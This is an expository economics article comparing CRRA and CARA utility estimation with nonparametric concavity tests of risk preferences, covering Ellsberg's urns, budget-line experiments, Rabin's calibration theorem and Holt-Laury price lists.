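# Parametric and nonparametric estimation of choice under uncertainty: CRRA and CARA utility compared with concavity alone

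## Expected utility, risk aversion and the data used to measure them

To predict decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as buying insurance or shares, economists need to know how much a person dislikes risk, and they have to infer this from the person's choices. Almost every method relies on a utility function, a curve that assigns a value to each sum of money. The more the curve bends, the more the person gives up to avoid risk.

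Researchers can't observe a person's utility curve, so they have to assume something about its shape. They usually pick a formula with one unknown number and estimate that number from the person's choices. The two standard formulas have constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) and constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Researchers can instead assume only that the curve rises and never gets steeper, and test whether any such curve fits the choices. A formula gives a definite number for each person, but that number can be misleading if the true curve has a different shape. The weaker assumption avoids this error but usually gives a less definite answer.

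### Expected utility and risk aversion

Take a gamble that pays $36 or $100 on the toss of a fair coin. Its expected value is $68. In expected utility theory a person does not average the sums of money themselves but the utilities of those sums. A gamble that pays x₁ with probability μ₁, x₂ with probability μ₂ and so on has the value

μ₁u(x₁) + μ₂u(x₂) + … + μₙu(xₙ),

and the person chooses the option for which this value is highest. The function u is the Bernoulli utility function. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, trace the model to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and its formal version to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Its central axiom is independence: someone who prefers gamble P to gamble Q also prefers a coin toss between P and some third gamble R to a coin toss between Q and R. People violate this axiom in systematic ways, which is why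 theorists have also built models that generalize expected utility.

Suppose that a person has utility u(x) = √x and faces a gamble that pays $36 or $100 with equal probability. The payoffs have utilities of 6 and 10, so the gamble has an expected utility of 8. A sure $64 also has a utility of 8, so $64 is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that this person values as much as the gamble. It is $4 below the gamble's expected value of $68, and economists call that gap the risk premium.

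The premium is positive because the square root is concave, with each extra dollar adding less utility than the one before. Going from $68 up to $100 adds about 1.75 to utility, while going from $68 down to $36 takes away about 2.25. In general, a utility function u is concave if an extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before. Under expected utility, a person with a concave u never prefers a gamble to its expected value in cash. A straight line is also concave and describes a risk-neutral person, who cares only about expected value, so concavity rules out only risk seeking.

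A logarithmic function, u(x) = ln x, bends more than the square root, and here it gives a certainty equivalent of $60. To compare such curves one needs a measure of bending. The second derivative u″ will not do by itself, because multiplying u by ten multiplies u″ by ten and changes no choice. Dividing by the slope u′ solves the problem and gives the two Arrow-Pratt measures:

absolute risk aversion = −u″(x)/u′(x)

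relative risk aversion = −x u″(x)/u′(x)

Economists had linked risk aversion with concavity since Bernoulli, but as Kimball notes, John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow introduced the measure only in 1964 and 1965. Relative risk aversion is 1/2 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm at every value of x. For an even chance of gaining or losing a fraction h of one's wealth, the risk premium as a share of wealth is roughly relative risk aversion times h²/2. Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) also rely on this approximation in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*. If we treat the $68 as wealth, h is 32/68, and the approximation gives premiums of $3.76 for the square root and $7.53 for the logarithm, compared with exact values of $4 and $8.

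The two standard formulas each hold one of these measures fixed at every sum of money:

CRRA: u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) if ρ ≠ 1, and u(x) = ln x if ρ = 1

CARA: u(x) = −e^(−Ax), with A > 0

In the first, ρ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Setting ρ = 1/2 gives the square root, apart from a factor of two that doesn't affect choices. In the second, A is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. With A = 0.01 per dollar, the certainty equivalent of the coin toss is about $63, which is between the values for the two CRRA people on this gamble.

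### Known and unknown probabilities

Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin, and of ambiguity when they are not, as with an election or next year's share price, though many simply call the latter "uncertainty". Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used two urns to argue that the difference affects behaviour. Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour bet on, and nothing otherwise.

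Most of the people Ellsberg informally asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred Urn II to Urn I both when betting on red and when betting on black. No probabilities can explain both preferences. The first implies that they assign red in Urn I a probability below 1/2, and the second implies the same for black, yet the two probabilities must add up to 1. A minority preferred Urn I for both colours, which is just as inconsistent. The shape of u does not matter here because, with only two possible prizes, anyone who prefers more money to less wants the likelier bet.

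The pattern is hard to attribute to carelessness. Ellsberg tried his urn problems on leading decision theorists and asked them to reconsider any answer that broke the axioms. Several kept their answers, including Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms. Ellsberg also found that people still tended to avoid Urn I after seeing one red and one black ball drawn from it, though somewhat less strongly. Machina and Siniscalchi define ambiguity aversion as this preference for bets with known probabilities over ambiguous ones.

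Experiments have to separate a strict preference for known odds from indifference, since an indifferent person may choose the known odds anyway. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, used one bag with ten orange and ten green chips and another with 20 chips in unknown proportions. Each subject chose a winning colour and then answered three questions. In one, the two bets had equal prizes, and in the other two, a bet on one bag or the other paid a small bonus. A subject who gives up the bonus to bet on the known bag strictly prefers it.

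Savage's theory, from 1954, is subjective expected utility (SEU). Let s stand for a state of the world, such as "the ball is red", and xₛ for what the person receives in that state. The value of an option is

SEU: Σₛ μₛ u(xₛ),

which is the earlier formula except that the probabilities μₛ are now the person's own beliefs. Ellsberg's majority cannot be maximizing it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed an alternative in 1989, maxmin expected utility (MEU). In this model the person has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, holds a whole set Π of them, and judges each option by its worst case:

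MEU: the minimum, over all π in Π, of Σₛ πₛ u(xₛ)

If someone thinks the share of red balls in Urn I could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, and u($0) is zero, then under MEU a bet on either color from Urn I is worth 0.4 × u($100), while either bet on Urn II is worth 0.5 × u($100). This matches the majority's choices. If Π contains only one distribution, MEU reduces to SEU. Ellsberg's own proposal was milder, since he thought that many people don't expect the worst but act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates.

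### Two kinds of data

Most experiments present a series of choices between two lotteries, a design that Choi and colleagues describe as typical of the field. A well-known example is the list of ten pairs that Charles Holt and Susan Laury used in 2002. Each answer gives the researcher an inequality. Someone who chooses a coin toss between $36 and $100 over a sure $62 has a certainty equivalent of at least $62. Within the CRRA family, this means ρ is at most about 0.75, so a person with square-root utility takes the toss and a person with logarithmic utility takes the sure $62. Researchers need several such answers, at different prices or odds, to narrow the range of ρ.

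In a budget-line experiment the subject instead chooses one point from a continuous line of options. There are two states of the world, with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, and one asset for each. Asset 1 pays one token in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and asset 2 does the reverse. The subject buys x₁ units of the first at price p₁ and x₂ units of the second at price p₂, subject to

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ = 1.

Choi and colleagues ran this experiment at Berkeley with 93 undergraduates and staff. Each subject made 50 decisions by clicking on a line on a computer screen. The computer drew a new line at random for each decision, and every line met at least one axis at 50 tokens or more and neither axis beyond 100. The two states were equally likely for 47 subjects and had probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for the other 46. At the end, the computer picked one round at random for each subject and paid 50 cents for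 each token the subject held in the state that had occurred. Earnings averaged about $19, on top of a $5 participation fee.

A worked case shows what one click can tell. Let the states be equally likely and let the line run from 100 tokens on the first axis to 50 on the second, so that p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02. The subject can play safe and take 33.3 tokens in each state. Putting everything into the cheaper asset gives 100 tokens or none, with an expected value of 50, and a risk-neutral person does exactly that. In between, someone who maximizes expected utility with a smooth concave u picks the point where

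μ₁u′(x₁) / μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂.

With logarithmic utility this means 50 tokens in state 1 and 25 in state 2, and with square-root utility about 66.7 and 16.7. The condition also lets us infer relative slopes of u from choices, without assuming a formula for u. If someone maximizes expected utility with a smooth u and picks 50 and 25 on this line, their utility curve is exactly half as steep at 50 tokens as at 25.

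This is why Choi and colleagues regard a choice from a budget line as more informative than a choice between two lotteries. Fifty rounds are also enough to study each person separately, which mattered because subjects chose differently. One nearly always took equal amounts in both states, as if infinitely risk averse. Another divided spending almost evenly between the two assets, as logarithmic utility implies. Nobody in the equal-odds group always bought only the cheaper asset.

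Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, defines a dataset as a finite list of pairs (xᵏ, pᵏ). For one subject, xᵏ is the bundle of amounts chosen in round k and pᵏ is the prices in that round. Income needs no separate entry if the subject spent everything, because it then equals the cost of the chosen bundle. The same design works under ambiguity. In their market experiment, Echenique and colleagues let payoffs depend on a chip drawn from a bag of 30 red, yellow and blue chips in unknown proportions, or on the future path of a simulated share price. The researcher then has to infer both the probabilities μ and the utility function u from the choices.

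### What "nonparametric" means here

A researcher who assumes CRRA looks for the value of ρ that brings predicted choices closest to the actual ones. Echenique and colleagues instead test whether there is any increasing, concave u under which each chosen bundle has at least as high an expected utility as everything else the subject could have afforded in that round. If the probabilities are unknown, they also look for a belief μ. Both u and μ must stay the same in all rounds, and u must be the same in both states. They call such tests nonparametric because the tests impose no particular formula on utility, such as CRRA or CARA.

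The tests still make assumptions, the important one being that utility is concave. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) keep this assumption in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* partly because economists who apply expected utility mostly assume risk aversion as well, so they need to test the two together. Concavity also simplifies the mathematics. When u is concave, any bundle that satisfies the slope condition above is a best choice, and a whole dataset can be checked by solving a set of linear inequalities.

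They also offer an empirical reason. An expected utility maximizer whose u curves upward throughout would always choose a corner of the budget line, putting everything into one asset, and corner choices are very rare in the data they examined. Corners were more common at Berkeley. Of the 80 subjects for whom Choi and colleagues estimated CRRA preferences, 33 never chose one, but 20 did so in at least five of their 50 rounds. Risk-neutral people also choose corners, so these choices don't prove risk seeking. The scarcity of corners is evidence against a utility function that curves upward everywhere, but a function that curves upward only over some range can still lead to choices inside the line. The tests exclude such functions by assumption, so a subject who fails may have violated expected utility, or may have followed it with a utility function that is not concave.

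## What CRRA and CARA assume beyond concavity

A researcher who fits a CRRA or CARA utility function assumes that utility is concave and also assumes a rule for how choices change as the sums of money grow. This rule is easy to derive on a budget line because the slope condition has a simple solution for both functions.

### Demand on a two-state budget line

Away from the corners, the slope condition is μ₁u′(x₁)/μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂. For CRRA the slope u′(x) is x^(−ρ). Putting this into the condition and taking logarithms gives

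ln(x₁/x₂) = (1/ρ) × [ln(μ₁/μ₂) − ln(p₁/p₂)].

For CARA the slope is proportional to e^(−Ax), and the same steps give

x₁ − x₂ = (1/A) × [ln(μ₁/μ₂) − ln(p₁/p₂)].

The bracket measures how cheap asset 1 is relative to its probability. The person holds equal amounts of both assets when it is zero and more of asset 1 when it is positive, with a larger tilt if the coefficient is small. Neither equation contains the budget, so at given relative prices a CRRA person keeps the ratio of the two holdings fixed as the budget grows, while a CARA person keeps the difference fixed. Economists can test either rule on a subject's choices without estimating the coefficient.

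On the earlier line from 100 tokens to 50, with equally likely states, the bracket is ln 2, or about 0.693. For a CARA person with A = 0.0277, the gap between the two purchases is 0.693 divided by 0.0277, or 25 tokens, so this person buys 50 and 25, the same as a person with logarithmic utility. If the budget doubles, the person with logarithmic utility buys 100 and 50, while the CARA person buys about 83 and 58.

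Concavity requires neither. If u is strictly concave, a larger budget can't reduce either holding, and the person still holds at least as much of the cheaper asset as of the other. After a first choice of 50 and 25 tokens, the second choice can be anything from 66.7 tokens in each state to 150 in one and 25 in the other.

The two formulas also differ at the corners of the budget line, where a person holds only one asset. Under CRRA, the first token in a state has unlimited marginal value, so the person never chooses a corner. A CARA person chooses one when the budget is too small for the difference they want between the two holdings. For example, on a line from 20 tokens to 10, the CARA person above puts everything into asset 1. Subjects do choose corners, so Choi and colleagues had to adjust their data before fitting CRRA. In their main estimates, they replaced each zero with one thousandth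 of the other holding. In a simpler regression, based on the CRRA equation above, they dropped the corner choices, and they suspect that this made subjects look more risk averse than they were.

Another difficulty with CRRA is how to treat money that the subject owns outside the experiment. If this wealth, w, counts, the CRRA equation fixes the ratio of w + x₁ to w + x₂, but researchers seldom observe w. Choi and colleagues followed the usual practice of setting it to zero. The choice of 50 and 25 implies ρ = 1 if w is zero, but ρ ≈ 29 if w is 1,000 tokens. CARA fixes the difference between the two amounts instead, so w cancels out.

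Partly for this reason, Choi and colleagues also fitted CARA. Both models included a second parameter for disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to the worse outcome. After they rescaled the coefficients by each subject's average holding, the CRRA and CARA estimates were strongly linearly related. So the choice of formula may hardly affect which subjects in an experiment look more risk averse, but it matters much more for predicting choices over other sums from the fitted curve.

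### Extrapolating from one valuation

Suppose a person values an even chance of 50 or 150 at 86.6. Logarithmic utility gives this value, because √(50 × 150) is 86.6, and so does CARA with A ≈ 0.0113. The table gives each function's value for the same gamble in two separate cases, one with both payoffs multiplied by ten and one with 1,000 added to both. The last column gives the values that are possible if we know only that the person values the original gamble at 86.6 and that u is increasing and concave.

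| Even chance of | Logarithmic utility | CARA, A ≈ 0.0113 | Any concave u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 150 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 (observed) |
| 500 or 1,500 | 866.0 | 561.5 | above 500, up to 1,000 |
| 1,050 or 1,150 | 1,098.9 | 1,086.6 | above 1,050, up to 1,100 |

Multiplying the payoffs by ten multiplies the gamble's value under logarithmic utility by ten. Under CARA, absolute risk aversion stays the same while the spread grows tenfold, so the gamble is worth little more than its worst outcome. Adding 1,000 to each payoff instead raises the CARA value by exactly 1,000. Under logarithmic utility, the gap of 100 between the payoffs is now small relative to their size, so the risk premium falls from 13.4 to 1.1.

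The range under concavity is so wide because the first valuation constrains u only between 50 and 150. Above 150 the curve may continue as a straight line, in which case the person is risk neutral about the multiplied gamble and values it at 1,000. It may also become almost flat just above 500, in which case the person values the gamble at barely more than 500.

Gu, Bhattacharjya and Subramanian (2018) point out in *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* that the exponential and power families, with the straight line and the logarithm as limiting cases, are the only ones with constant absolute or relative risk aversion. If a person's true utility curve lies outside the chosen family, the fitted curve will miss some of its points, even if the person answers every question consistently. Gu and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can be large.

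### Rabin's calibration theorem

Under concavity alone, a researcher can infer little about larger gambles from one valuation. The researcher can infer much more by assuming that the person would make the same small choice at every level of wealth. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, explains a theorem that shows this, assuming nothing about u except that it is an increasing, concave function of total wealth. In one case, a person who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

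The clearest derivation is by Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, who reach a slightly weaker version with a loss of $1,680. If W is the person's wealth, turning down the small bet means that

u(W + 110) − u(W) ≤ u(W) − u(W − 100).

Since u is concave, the left side is at least 110 times the slope at W + 110, and the right side is at most 100 times the slope at W − 100. An extra dollar at W + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as an extra dollar at W − 100. These wealth levels are $210 apart, and the person rejects the bet at every level, so the value of an extra dollar is multiplied by at most 10/11 with each further $210.

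This limits how much utility any prize can add. Let an extra dollar at W add 1 unit of utility. The first $210 of gains then adds at most 210, the next $210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on, so even infinitely many such gains add no more than 210 × 11 = 2,310. The first $210 of losses lowers utility by at least 210, and each further $210 lowers it by at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. Eight such losses, or $1,680, lower utility by about 2,400 or more, which exceeds the most any prize can add. This person would therefore turn down a coin toss that risks $1,680, however large the prize.

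The person doesn't have to reject the bet at every level of wealth. Suppose that someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and that we know only that u is concave above that. Rabin calculates that this person, with lifetime wealth of $340,000, will refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

A CARA person makes the same decision about a given bet at every level of wealth, so rejecting it once is enough to satisfy the theorem's premise. Bengt Hansson had already noticed the consequence in 1988. A CARA person who is indifferent between a sure $7 and a coin toss for $21 or nothing prefers the sure $7 to a 38 percent chance of any prize, however large, because CARA utility has an upper limit.

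Under CRRA, by contrast, absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises. With logarithmic utility of total wealth, a person rejects the $100/$110 bet only if they have less than $1,100. To reject it with $100,000, a CRRA person would need a ρ of about 91. Rabin concludes that expected utility of wealth predicts near risk neutrality over laboratory stakes. If he is right, the risk aversion that researchers find in experiments must come from something else.

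### Replies to the theorem

Cox and Sadiraj object that the axioms of expected utility allow the prizes to be either levels of total wealth or income, meaning gains and losses from the present decision. Their counterexample is a concave utility of income equal to y^0.9 for gains of at least $1 and 0.9y + 0.1 for anything lower. A person with this utility rejects the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth, yet will risk $1,680 for a gain of $3,412. The calibration argument fails here because wealth does not enter the function, so rejecting the bet at many levels of wealth gives no more information than rejecting it once.

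This reply differs from Rabin's preferred explanation partly in terminology. Rabin favours loss aversion: people judge changes from the status quo and mind losses more than they value equal gains. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, regard utility of income as another name for such reference dependence, and therefore as a departure from expected utility in the traditional sense. The practical result for budget-line experiments is much the same under either name. A researcher can fit a concave u to laboratory payoffs without running into Rabin's theorem, but cannot assume that this u is the subject's utility of lifetime wealth.

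Income utility doesn't solve every problem of this kind, though. Cox and Sadiraj show that a different pattern of aversion to small risks, in which all payoffs are positive, would have equally implausible consequences for any theory with a concave utility of money. Loss aversion couldn't help, because none of the payoffs are losses. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether people show this pattern.

Another reply disputes the premise that people reject the small bet at all levels of wealth. Most experiments show only that different people, with different wealth, reject such bets. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, instead varied the money at stake for each of 590 students at Georgia State University. Each student made 28 choices between a sure sum and a risky lottery with a slightly higher expected value. One choice was between a sure $15 and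 an even chance of $7 or $25, and another was between a sure $135 and an even chance of $127 or $145. In both, the lottery pays either $8 less or $10 more than the sure sum. The estimated probability of a safe choice fell from 0.68 when the sure sum was $15 to 0.33 when it was $135.

Harrison and colleagues conclude that the premise is false for these students, but don't extend the claim to other populations. Bleichrodt and colleagues, by contrast, cite a 2013 experiment by Cox, Sadiraj and two co-authors as evidence that people do have the preferences Rabin assumed. Harrison and colleagues note that its subjects were in Calcutta and at a European casino, and that some of the casino procedures were unusual.

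If utility depends only on the laboratory money, CARA predicts the same answer to both choices above, while logarithmic utility, a case of CRRA, predicts the sure $15 in the first and the gamble in the second. On average, the students' answers shifted in the direction that logarithmic utility predicts. Such a large shift is harder to explain if utility depends on total wealth, because an extra $120 would hardly change most students' wealth.

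Other theorists have tried to explain the rejections by how people weight probabilities. Under rank-dependent utility, a person may give the better outcome of a coin toss a weight below one half. If the weight is below 10/21, or about 0.476, a person with linear utility rejects an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at every level of wealth. Bleichrodt and colleagues accept that this could explain the rejections in theory. They designed an experiment to separate changes in the reference point from changes in the outcomes, and concluded that reference dependence is the cause and that probability weighting contributes nothing.

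Giving up expected utility does not in general remove the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to it. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) finds that models in which choices are partly random also give counterintuitive predictions from small stakes to other stakes.

In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) reach a still more general result by considering the risks people already face. Suppose a person's wealth follows a logistic distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal, with a standard deviation of $200. Accepting an independent lose $10/gain $11 bet then gives them at least as good a chance of ending up above any given level of wealth as declining it. Everyone who prefers more money to less should therefore accept,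 whatever the shape of their utility function. If wealth is normally distributed, the required standard deviation is larger, at $3,319 in an example where wealth averages $100,000 and cannot fall below zero.

Many people bear risks of this size and still reject such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of a US bank, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71 percent turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. They attribute this to narrow framing, in which people judge a bet separately from the other risks they face. This again suggests that a curve fitted to small bets describes how people treat those bets, and may be of little use for predicting how they would treat their wealth as a whole.

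### Families with a second parameter

Researchers who find CRRA and CARA too rigid can add a parameter before giving up formulas altogether. The best-known extension is hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA), in which the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion is a linear function of money:

−u′(x)/u″(x) = a + bx.

Setting a = 0 gives CRRA with ρ = 1/b, and setting b = 0 gives CARA with A = 1/a. If a and b are both positive, absolute risk aversion falls as x grows and relative risk aversion rises. If a is negative and b is positive, both fall. Perets and Yashiv (2015) attribute the wide use of HARA in macroeconomics and finance to its theoretical convenience and relative empirical success.

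When b is positive, HARA is the same as CRRA with a fixed sum a/b added to every payoff. A researcher who estimates outside wealth along with ρ is therefore fitting a HARA function. With relative prices fixed, the two holdings still move along a straight line as the budget grows, but the line need not pass through the origin. In the extrapolation example, HARA functions with nonnegative parameters that value the first gamble at 86.6 can give the multiplied gamble any value from 561.5 to 866. The researcher needs a second observation to choose among them.

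Saha (1993), in *Expo-Power Utility*, proposed another family, which we can write as

u(x) = −e^(−βx^α), with αβ > 0.

Expo-power utility has relative risk aversion of 1 − α + αβx^α and reduces to CARA when α = 1. Absolute risk aversion falls with x if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1, while relative risk aversion rises if α is positive and falls if it is negative. When α is above 1, the function is convex at small sums, so a researcher who wants concavity has to restrict the range of payoffs. Saha also found in numerical analysis that arbitrary assumptions about risk preferences may bias estimates of how people respond to risk. Expo-power relaxes those assumptions, but like HARA it lets relative risk aversion change in only one direction, whereas concavity alone allows it to rise over some sums and fall over others.

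## Lottery choices: fitting an assumed curve or measuring utility directly

Economists have measured risk aversion in hundreds of experiments with price lists, in which a subject answers a series of similar questions and the researcher looks for the point where the answers change. The standard version comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). It gives a range for the CRRA coefficient from only ten choices, but the range depends heavily on the assumed utility formula. Other researchers have tried to test or measure the shape of utility without assuming a formula.

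### From safe choices to a coefficient

In each row of the list, the subject chooses between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The payoffs stay the same, but the probability p of the higher payoff rises from 1/10 in the first row to 1 in the last. In the first row, the safe lottery's expected value is $1.17 higher, so only a strong risk seeker chooses the risky one. The last row offers a sure $2.00 or a sure $3.85. Most subjects start with the safe lottery and later switch to the risky one, and the researcher counts the safe choices.

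An expected utility maximizer chooses the safe lottery as long as

p/(1−p) < [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)].

The right side is a fixed number for each person, equal to the utility that the safe lottery saves in the bad case divided by the utility it gives up in the good case. For a risk-neutral person it is 1.50/1.85, or 0.81. The left side rises from 0.67 in the fourth row to 1 in the fifth, so this person makes four safe choices. With square-root utility the right side is 1.73, which gives six safe choices, and with logarithmic utility it is 4.23, which gives eight.

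The researcher infers ρ from the number of safe choices. Someone who makes six has chosen the safe lottery when p/(1−p) was 1.5 and the risky one when it was 2.33, so the right side must lie between these numbers. Under CRRA, the right side equals 1.5 when ρ is about 0.41 and 2.33 when ρ is about 0.68, so ρ lies between those two values. The table shows Holt and Laury's intervals and the share of subjects in each, at the original payoffs and at payoffs 20 times as high. A negative ρ means convex utility, and therefore risk seeking.

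| Safe choices | Implied ρ under CRRA | Original payoffs | 20 times the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 6% |

The last two columns are a problem for CRRA. Multiplying every payoff by 20 multiplies both utility differences by the same factor, so under CRRA nobody should change their answers. But the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0. Of the 150 subjects who faced the higher payoffs for real money, 84 made more safe choices than before and only 20 made fewer. The average reached 7.2 at 90 times the original payoffs, though only 18 people took part in those sessions. The average fell back to between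 5.3 and 5.5 when subjects repeated the original list, so practice alone doesn't explain the rise. Raising hypothetical payoffs didn't have this effect.

CARA has the opposite problem. With A = 0.2 per dollar, it predicts five safe choices at the original payoffs, which is about right, but nine at 20 times those payoffs, which is too many. Holt and Laury therefore fitted Saha's expo-power function along with a parameter for random error. Their estimates correspond to α = 0.731 and β = 0.029 in the notation above. On this curve, relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 at $2 to about 1.2 at $180, while absolute risk aversion falls. The curve fits the group averages well at all four payoff levels.

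### Many curves for each number of safe choices

A good fit doesn't establish that utility has the assumed shape. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, show that the price list leaves much of the shape undetermined. In their version, the safe lottery pays $21 or $16 and the risky one $38.50 or $1. Six safe choices then imply a ρ between 0.37 and 0.64. This interval differs slightly from the original one because $21 is a little more than ten times the original $2.00, while the other three prizes are exactly ten times the originals.

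Rescaling u or adding a constant to it changes no choice, so we can set u(1) = 0 and u(38.5) = 1. That leaves two unknown numbers, u(16) and u(21). Someone who makes six safe choices must satisfy

1 − (2/3)u(16) ≤ u(21) ≤ 1 − (3/7)u(16).

Many pairs of numbers do. Here are three, with the curve's average slope between neighbouring prizes, in thousandths of a unit of utility per dollar.

| Shape of utility | u(16) | u(21) | Slope, $1–16 | Slope, $16–21 | Slope, $21–38.50 |
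|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 0.60 | 0.70 | 40 | 20 | 17 |
| Flattest in the middle | 0.62 | 0.64 | 41 | 4 | 21 |
| Steepest in the middle | 0.45 | 0.75 | 30 | 60 | 14 |

All three people make six safe choices. Their answers depend only on how much utility rises from $1 to $16 compared with how much it rises from $21 to $38.50. The answers contain no separate information about the slope between $16 and $21, which a researcher needs to tell whether the curve is concave. Goeree and García-Pola show that this holds for any number of safe choices.

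CRRA fills this gap by assuming a relationship between u(16) and u(21). Each value of ρ implies one pair of these utilities, and together the pairs form a single curve through the set of possible pairs. The researcher assigns each subject to the stretch of this curve that fits their answers, even if the subject's true utilities lie far from it. Using CARA or expo-power utility instead only changes the curve.

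The excluded shapes can make sense. Goeree and García-Pola suggest that people may see little difference between $16 and $21 and care more about avoiding $1 or getting $38.50. Their utility would then be flattest in the middle, and they would avoid risks that could leave them with the worst prize but seek risks that could win them the best one.

In the published version of their study of price lists, Drichoutis and Lusk (2016) report that two models fit the original Holt-Laury list equally well. One assumes CRRA and estimates the amount of random error, and the other estimates the two utility differences without any formula. Better statistics can't settle which model is right with these data.

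If subjects maximize expected utility, the list provides some evidence about risk aversion, so Goeree and García-Pola go too far in concluding that it is unfit to measure risk aversion of any kind. A person with convex utility makes at most four safe choices, so making five or more rules out convexity. It also implies that utility is steeper on average between $1 and $16 than between $21 and $38.50. This is weaker than concavity, but it is evidence that an extra dollar matters less at the top of the range than at the bottom.

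### Testing concavity with mean-preserving spreads

Goeree and García-Pola also tested concavity directly, using Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's 1970 result that a risk-averse person prefers any lottery to a mean-preserving spread of it. Such a spread moves probability from one prize to a lower and a higher prize without changing the expected value.

One of their lotteries pays $1 with 21 percent probability, $16 with 16 percent and $21 with 63 percent. To spread the $16 prize, they replaced its 16 percent chance with an extra 4 percent chance of $1 and an extra 12 percent chance of $21. To spread the $21 prize instead, they replaced its 63 percent chance with an extra 49 percent chance of $16 and a 14 percent chance of $38.50. All three lotteries have an expected value of $16.

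Someone who prefers the original lottery to the spread of the $16 prize must have

0.16 × u(16) ≥ 0.04 × u(1) + 0.12 × u(21).

Since u(1) = 0, this means u(16) is at least three quarters of u(21), so the curve is at least as steep below $16 as between $16 and $21. Similarly, preferring the original to the spread of the $21 prize shows that the curve doesn't get steeper above $21. With four prizes, the two conditions together are equivalent to concavity. A lottery with K prizes requires K − 2 such comparisons.

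The test also covers expected utility. Dividing the inequality by 0.16 removes the probability of the $16 prize, so an expected utility maximizer should give the same pair of answers whichever lottery the researcher starts from, unless indifferent. Goeree and García-Pola used six starting lotteries, which gave 12 comparisons for each of their 72 subjects. The subjects took part online, completed the price list first and earned an average of about 49 Australian dollars.

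| Pair of answers | Implied shape of utility | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original both times | Concave | 29.6% |
| Takes only the spread of the $16 prize | Steepest in the middle | 19.2% |
| Takes only the spread of the $21 prize | Flattest in the middle | 36.3% |
| Takes both spreads | Convex | 14.8% |

On the price list, 69.4 percent of the same subjects made five or more safe choices, much as in earlier studies. The answers that this safer group gave to the new questions were consistent with concavity 29.7 percent of the time, almost exactly the average for all subjects. Only two of the 72 subjects gave the same pair of answers in all six cases, and only one of those two had concave utility. Goeree and García-Pola infer that assuming CRRA raises the apparent share of risk-averse choices from 30 percent to almost 70 percent.

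These two percentages are not directly comparable because the higher one is a share of people and the lower one is a share of pairs of answers. Random answers would also look risk averse more often in one task than in the other. A subject who answered at random would appear concave in a quarter of cases, but one who picked a switching point at random would make five or more safe choices about half the time. The lack of any correlation between the two tasks is stronger evidence that they measure different things, although random answers also weaken correlations.

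### Noise, indifference and probability weighting

Requiring identical answers in all six cases is a strict test for people who make mistakes. If all 72 subjects maximized expected utility but chose against their own preference a quarter of the time, we would expect only about two to be fully consistent. If they made mistakes in a tenth of their choices, we would expect about 20.

Researchers can use a less strict standard. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), which applies a different test to 103 subjects and 37 pairs of lotteries, allows a certain number of choices to be deleted before a subject fails. In Goeree and García-Pola's data, 16 subjects gave the same pair of answers in at least five of the six cases, compared with about one if everyone had answered at random. These subjects were no closer to the standard model of risk aversion, since only 25 percent of their answers fitted concavity,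 but 16 people are too few for a precise estimate.

Goeree and García-Pola also found that the distribution of all subjects' answers differed between the six cases. Under expected utility, a fixed rate of mistakes would not produce this difference, but a varying rate could. In logit and probit models of random error, people make more mistakes when two options are closer in utility. Here the difference in expected utility is proportional to the probability that a spread moves, which ranges from 9 to 64 percent.

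Another difficulty is that subjects had to choose even if they were risk neutral and therefore indifferent between every spread and the original lottery. Goeree and García-Pola show that the choices as a whole were not random, but a sizeable group may still have been close to risk neutral, as we would expect from Rabin's argument at such small stakes.

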